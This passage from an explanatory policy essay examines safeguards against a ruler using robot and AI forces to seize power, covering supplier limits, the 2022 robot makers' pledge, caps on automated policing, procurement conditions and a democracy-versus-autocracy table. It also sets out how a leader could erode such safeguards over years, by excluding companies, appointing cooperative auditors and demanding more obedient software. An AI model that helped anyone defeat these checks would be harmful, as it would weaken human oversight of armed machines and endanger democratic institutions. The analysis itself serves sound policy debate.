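A fixed limit published before the sale is much easier to defend than one with exceptions the company decides case by case, because the government knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. The Pentagon's negotiator said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. An officer who had to make that call during a missile attack would have good reason to object.

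But a company's limit on use protects very little if the government can easily buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If each capable company independently had a 70% chance of refusing to build robots that put the president above the law, the government would have a 30% chance of finding a willing supplier with one company to ask and an 83% chance with five. Buying from several companies protects a country from a secret loyalty but makes any one company's refusal less useful. Limits on use would work better if a law imposed them on every supplier.

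### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. The companies were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

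The pledge has no penalties, and some important companies did not sign. One was Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared at an American military trade show the year before with a rifle on its back. A customer can also add a weapon after buying a robot. News outlets identified the armed robot dog that Chinese soldiers demonstrated in Cambodia in 2024 as a Unitree machine, though Unitree has denied selling its robots to the army.

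Companies can also drop their pledges, as Google did in February 2025 with its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Even if every company kept its pledge, police could still buy hundreds of unarmed robots and use them to block the doors of a parliament or follow opposition leaders home.

### Limits on domestic use and on the automated share

A legislature could ban armed robots from police work, keep the army's robots off the streets unless it votes to allow them, or limit how much of a security force's work machines may do. Limiting the machines' share of the work would directly preserve the ruler's need for human soldiers and police.

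The right limit on the machines' share of the work depends on what the legislature wants to prevent. In the imaginary force of 20,000 described earlier, a ruler with 1,800 unconditional loyalists could seal off parliament and arrest the opposition's leaders once machines did about 12% of the work. A 10% limit would leave him about 340 people short. A 50% limit would not protect parliament, but it would still stop him from suppressing a nationwide uprising, for which he would need 10,700 people.

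The limit would have to apply to each region's forces separately, or the ruler could concentrate the whole country's robots in the capital. It would also have to count contractors, since otherwise a government could meet the limit by hiring a company that owned the robots.

For an army, such a limit could mean sending soldiers to die in jobs that machines could do, so few countries at risk of invasion would accept it. A limit on police robots would do little to weaken the military. But a president could then use the army's robots at home, so the country would also need to ban their domestic use. Robots built to control streets in a foreign city could also control streets in the capital, which makes this the hardest objection to answer. Judges could enforce the ban as long as they remained independent, but a legislature friendly to the president could repeal it, and a president with emergency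 powers might suspend it.

Congress has considered narrower limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and its use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These are close to the two uses that Anthropic refused. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Both bills, and the defence bill that would write the Pentagon's weapon reviews into law, will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

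An earlier surveillance bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, came closer to passing. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would make it harder for police to arrest protest organisers before a demonstration. If police can prevent crowds from forming by making such arrests, the law may matter more than a ban on armed robots.

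### Conditions on research money and purchases

A government can also attach conditions when it pays for robots. Before funding software that lets one person direct a hundred robots, a research agency could require a public review of how a future government might use it at home. The contract could specify that the software must require a second person's approval when used in a city and send its records to an inspector outside the army. Before the army bought the finished robots, independent testers could check whose orders the robots would obey in a constitutional dispute.

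The reviews would slow research, and some companies might turn down the contracts. Secret projects would be harder to review in public, though a legislative committee could examine them privately. The head of the agency could waive the conditions unless the legislature had made them law, and a later legislature could leave them out of the next budget. Legislators can also cut off a project's funding, as Congress largely did with Total Information Awareness.

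Another weakness of conditions on research is that inventions change owners. American universities and companies normally own the inventions they make with federal research money. Police might buy a later model years after the research contract ended, as with BigDog and Spot. The funding agency could require the firm to pass the conditions on to its customers, but it would struggle to establish how much of the later robot came from the original research. Rulers can also avoid the conditions entirely by buying cheap commercial machines.

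Purchase conditions avoid this problem because they apply to everything the government buys, whoever paid for the research. But the government also sets the conditions, and it can use them to increase its control over suppliers. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause does this, as does the June 2026 memorandum's rule that no company may be able to switch off AI that troops depend on. A legislature that wanted purchase conditions to restrain the president would have to write them itself and refuse to fund robots that don't meet them.

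### A democracy and an autocracy

Suppose two rulers want to use robots against their opponents. One is a president in a democracy who has lost an election and has five weeks left in office. The courts there are still independent, and the opposition controls parliament. The other is an autocrat who appoints the judges and can imprison any legislator who opposes him.

| Safeguard | In the democracy | In the autocracy |
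|---|---|---|
| Robots that refuse unlawful orders | Can delay him, especially with a short list of forbidden acts | Fails, because he writes the laws and can replace the software |
| Divided command | Works if parliament or another independent body must approve domestic use | Survives mainly to protect him from his generals |
| Several suppliers | Helps against a secret loyalty or a hacker | May survive for the same reason |
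| Outside audits | Work if the auditors can publish what they find | Fail, unless he wants to check the robots for himself |
| Limits set by companies | Can warn the public, but he may find another supplier | Only a foreign company could safely refuse |
| Limits on domestic use or automation | Judges can enforce them if they act in time | Fail |
| Conditions on research and purchases | Parliament can enforce them through the budget | Only foreign funders and sellers could impose them |

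The democratic president's main difficulty is lack of time. Five weeks is too short to buy a new robot force, and probably too short to retrain and test an existing one secretly. If the robots are already programmed to refuse orders to close parliament, and their software can't be updated without parliament's signature, he would have to break their security or rely on people instead. Safeguards in the machines could keep parliament open for the several days a court might take to rule against him, and the ruling could then persuade soldiers and officials to stop obeying him. Conditions on next year's budget would come too late unless parliament had adopted them before the robots were bought.

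He would have a better chance if he had begun several years earlier, excluding reluctant companies, appointing cooperative auditors and asking for more obedient software, each time citing an urgent military need. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects some to hold, such as limits that technology enforces and oversight that the leader cannot abolish alone. It also argues that leaders may think seriously of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so even an imperfect safeguard could prevent an attempt. This is plausible, but no country has yet tested it with a robot force.

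Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, and few of them would help people living under an autocrat. He has reason to divide command and buy robots from several companies, since both make it harder for a general or a supplier to overthrow him, but he would keep the power to command all the robots himself.

Foreign suppliers could do more to restrain the ruler by refusing to sell him complete robots, parts or software updates. Their governments could require this through export controls. The United States already bars aid to foreign military and police units when there is credible evidence that they have committed gross violations of human rights, and it could adopt a similar rule for sales of police robots. It would have to act before the ruler had his own engineers and a large stock of spare parts, and persuade other exporters to do the same. Chinese companies sell robots for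 far less than American companies do, so if only the United States banned sales, he might just buy from China.
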